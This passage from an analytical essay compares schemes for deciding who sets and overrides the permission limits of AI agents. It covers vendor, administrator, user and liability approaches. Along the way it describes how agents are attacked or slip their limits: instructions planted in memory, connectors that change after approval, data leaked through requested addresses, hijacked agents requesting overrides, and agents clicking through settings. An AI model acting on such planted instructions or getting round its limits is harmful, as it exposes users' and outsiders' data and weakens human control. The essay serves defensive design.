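This scheme works best for the office worker. She rarely needs a command to run outside the virtual machine, so she loses little, and asking her about one would only confuse her. Her administrator can restrict which folders she shares and which local connectors she adds.

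But the virtual machine doesn't protect her email, and although she can't read the command, she may know better than an administrator whether a client should see a draft contract. Because expertise depends on the question as well as the person, Anthropic's principle is easier to defend if administrators decide about commands and network addresses and users decide about recipients and content.

The scheme also relies on experts to use what they know, and the surveys suggest that developers often don't. Even experts aren't entitled to risk other people's data just because they are skilled.

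Vendors can't examine each user, so they set limits by product. A beginner who installs Claude Code gets the settings meant for developers. A beginner at home also has no administrator to set the boundary, so the vendor would have to.

### By effect

Another option is to divide the decision by what an action could do, regardless of who requests it. Users would decide on actions that affect only themselves and can be undone. Actions that affect other people or can't be undone would face a stricter limit, such as a second person's approval or an outright block. Mehta and Agarwal hold part of this view. They would keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, and make many more of the other actions safe enough to run without review.

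This scheme protects outsiders best, because it lets users accept only their own losses. An automatic reviewer like OpenAI's, by contrast, can approve a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorised it. The user's authorisation shouldn't be enough if the risk falls on somebody else.

Sorting the actions is hard, however. GitHub's sample policy lets Copilot run any command that begins with "npm test" without a prompt, but these harmless-sounding commands, like the routine build command, can run malicious code hidden in the project. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in the agent's memory returns every time the agent starts, even though saving a note there looks private and easy to reverse. Anthropic also points out that a connector on someone else's server can change its behaviour after the user has approved it, so even a correct classification can go out of date.

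Small error rates also add up. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 50 of which could do irreversible harm, and a classifier catches 90% of those 50 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The user gets 244 prompts, of which 199 are false alarms, and five potentially harmful actions go ahead without a prompt. Because more than four in five prompts are false alarms, approval fatigue is likely to return.

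Vendors and deployers can make the classification of an action matter less by changing the action's effects. Backups make a deletion reversible. A mail program could hold each message for ten minutes so that the office worker has time to cancel it. Replit's read-only copy lets its agent study live data without being able to damage it. No similar measure works once a secret has left the computer, so this scheme needs its strictest limits on outgoing data.

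### By responsibility

The remaining scheme lets people loosen a default but makes them accept more of the liability if they do. The dialog Claude Code shows before bypass mode is a simple version. The scheme works best for an organisation that understands the risk and could pay for the damage. A research institute, for example, might decide that open network access is worth the risk, buy insurance and watch the agent closely.

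It works less well for people who can't pay. In the earlier example, opening the network left the developer 70 better off and cost other people 120. If she could expect to pay only 50 before going bankrupt, she would still come out 20 ahead and open the network.

Vendors could also abuse the scheme by shipping a default too strict to work with, waiting for every customer to loosen it, and then blaming them for whatever happens. To prevent this, liability should shift to customers only if the default was usable. A court could ask what share of customers had kept the default. If nearly all of them had switched it off, the vendor would have a weak argument.

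If a developer at a company loosens a limit and customers sue, her employer usually bears most of the cost, so the employer has to decide who may loosen which limits. Clicking through a dialog can't remove an outsider's legal claim, so the scheme mainly affects how the vendor and the deployer divide the cost.

They also need a record of who changed the setting. Companies that manage Copilot's policy through GitHub's servers keep it in a shared project with a history of changes. Codex can record prompts, approval decisions and the network requests it allowed or blocked. Copilot can export similar records, but by default they don't include the user's account name. GitHub warns that fuller records may contain source code and secrets, so a company that collects them has more data that attackers could steal.

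### Where the schemes disagree

The table applies each scheme to the four people.

| | By layer | By expertise | By effect | By responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist on a spare laptop | Chooses everything above the vendor's minimum | Free if he is skilled; otherwise the vendor restricts him | Free on the laptop; limits on what the agent sends to others | Free, but may be unable to pay for harm |
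| Office worker with company email | Administrator decides whether the agent may send | Administrator sets a boundary without exceptions | Sorts and drafts freely; sending and permanent deletion face limits | Employer pays more if it loosens the default |
| Developer with a live database | Chooses within the administrator's limits | Can approve exceptions herself | Works freely on a copy; a second person approves changes to live data | Employer pays more if it allows direct access |
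| Security researcher | Needs an exception from the administrator | Gets open access | Faces the strictest limits | Gets open access if her employer accepts the liability |

The schemes differ least in the office worker's case. Each leaves her employer a large say over what the agent may do with company email, and they differ mainly on whether she can approve individual messages.

They disagree most about the researcher. Her expertise is a good reason to give her open access, but open access also let the agents in AISI's test act against strangers. A compromise would be a separate machine that holds no passwords and can download files but can't log in anywhere or post anything. An agent could still send out stolen data by hiding it in the address of a page it requests, and the restrictions might block some of her work.

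A vendor's fixed limit can also obstruct a researcher who tests whether companies' agents resist prompt injections, because she has to be able to send them. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email worded like a common prompt injection, it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks.

The expertise scheme seems wrong for the hobbyist. If he is a beginner, it restricts him on a laptop that holds nothing he would miss. The effect scheme makes more sense. It lets him ruin the laptop but still limits what his agent can do to other people, because even an old laptop can send spam or attack a website.

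Under the expertise scheme, the developer may approve a change to the live database because she understands it, but under the effect scheme her understanding isn't enough, because the records are about other people, whose losses also count. A layered scheme could produce either result, depending on the limits her administrator sets. A company can combine layers and effects, using layers to determine who may decide and effects to determine which actions need a stricter decision. Copilot's list of actions that always need fresh approval already lets an administrator do this.

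### Limits that anyone can delete

All four schemes are harder to apply to open-source agents, because anyone can copy the code, remove a check, and run or share the result. A "fixed" limit in OpenClaw would be a default that takes longer to change. Removing such a limit used to take a programmer, but now a user can ask a coding agent to do it.

Defaults still matter in open-source agents, since most people probably run the version they download without changing it. A protective default would help the careless hobbyist, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants an agent without limits. Strict rules for commercial vendors could push some frustrated users towards unrestricted copies.

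Limits outside the agent's code are more durable than limits inside it. The office worker's employer controls her laptop and can prevent her from installing OpenClaw. The company's database can reject any deletion attempted with the developer's key, whichever agent attempts it. The hobbyist controls his whole machine, so only his internet provider and the services he contacts can restrict him.

Copilot's policy file is somewhere in between. On Linux, it has to belong to the computer's administrator account, so employees can't edit it unless they have full control of the laptop. The file doesn't affect any other agent on the same computer.

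### Overrides that attackers can use

An override that helps the researcher can also help an attacker. The attacker may persuade her to use it, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, or get the agent to request it. Copilot's model, for example, can request to run a command outside the sandbox unless an administrator forbids such requests. An attacker who has already taken over the agent with a planted instruction may in effect have written the explanation that the user reads before agreeing.

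The override should therefore be somewhere the agent can't reach. A settings menu may not be enough, because an agent that can operate the screen could click through it. GitHub lets administrators switch that ability off in Copilot. A confirmation on the user's phone would be safer, as long as the agent has no access to the phone. A delay like Android's one-day wait would make it harder to rush the user.

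Dishonest users are a separate problem that researchers have mostly ignored. Michael and Roesner found that only one of the 21 designs dealt with malicious users.

If only administrators can override the limits, an attacker has fewer people to trick, but a single mistake affects the whole company. GitHub suggests letting staff propose changes to the policy, which helps administrators learn which limits get in the way. A coding agent could also propose changes, and an administrator who reviews dozens of proposals a week may start approving them without reading them closely.
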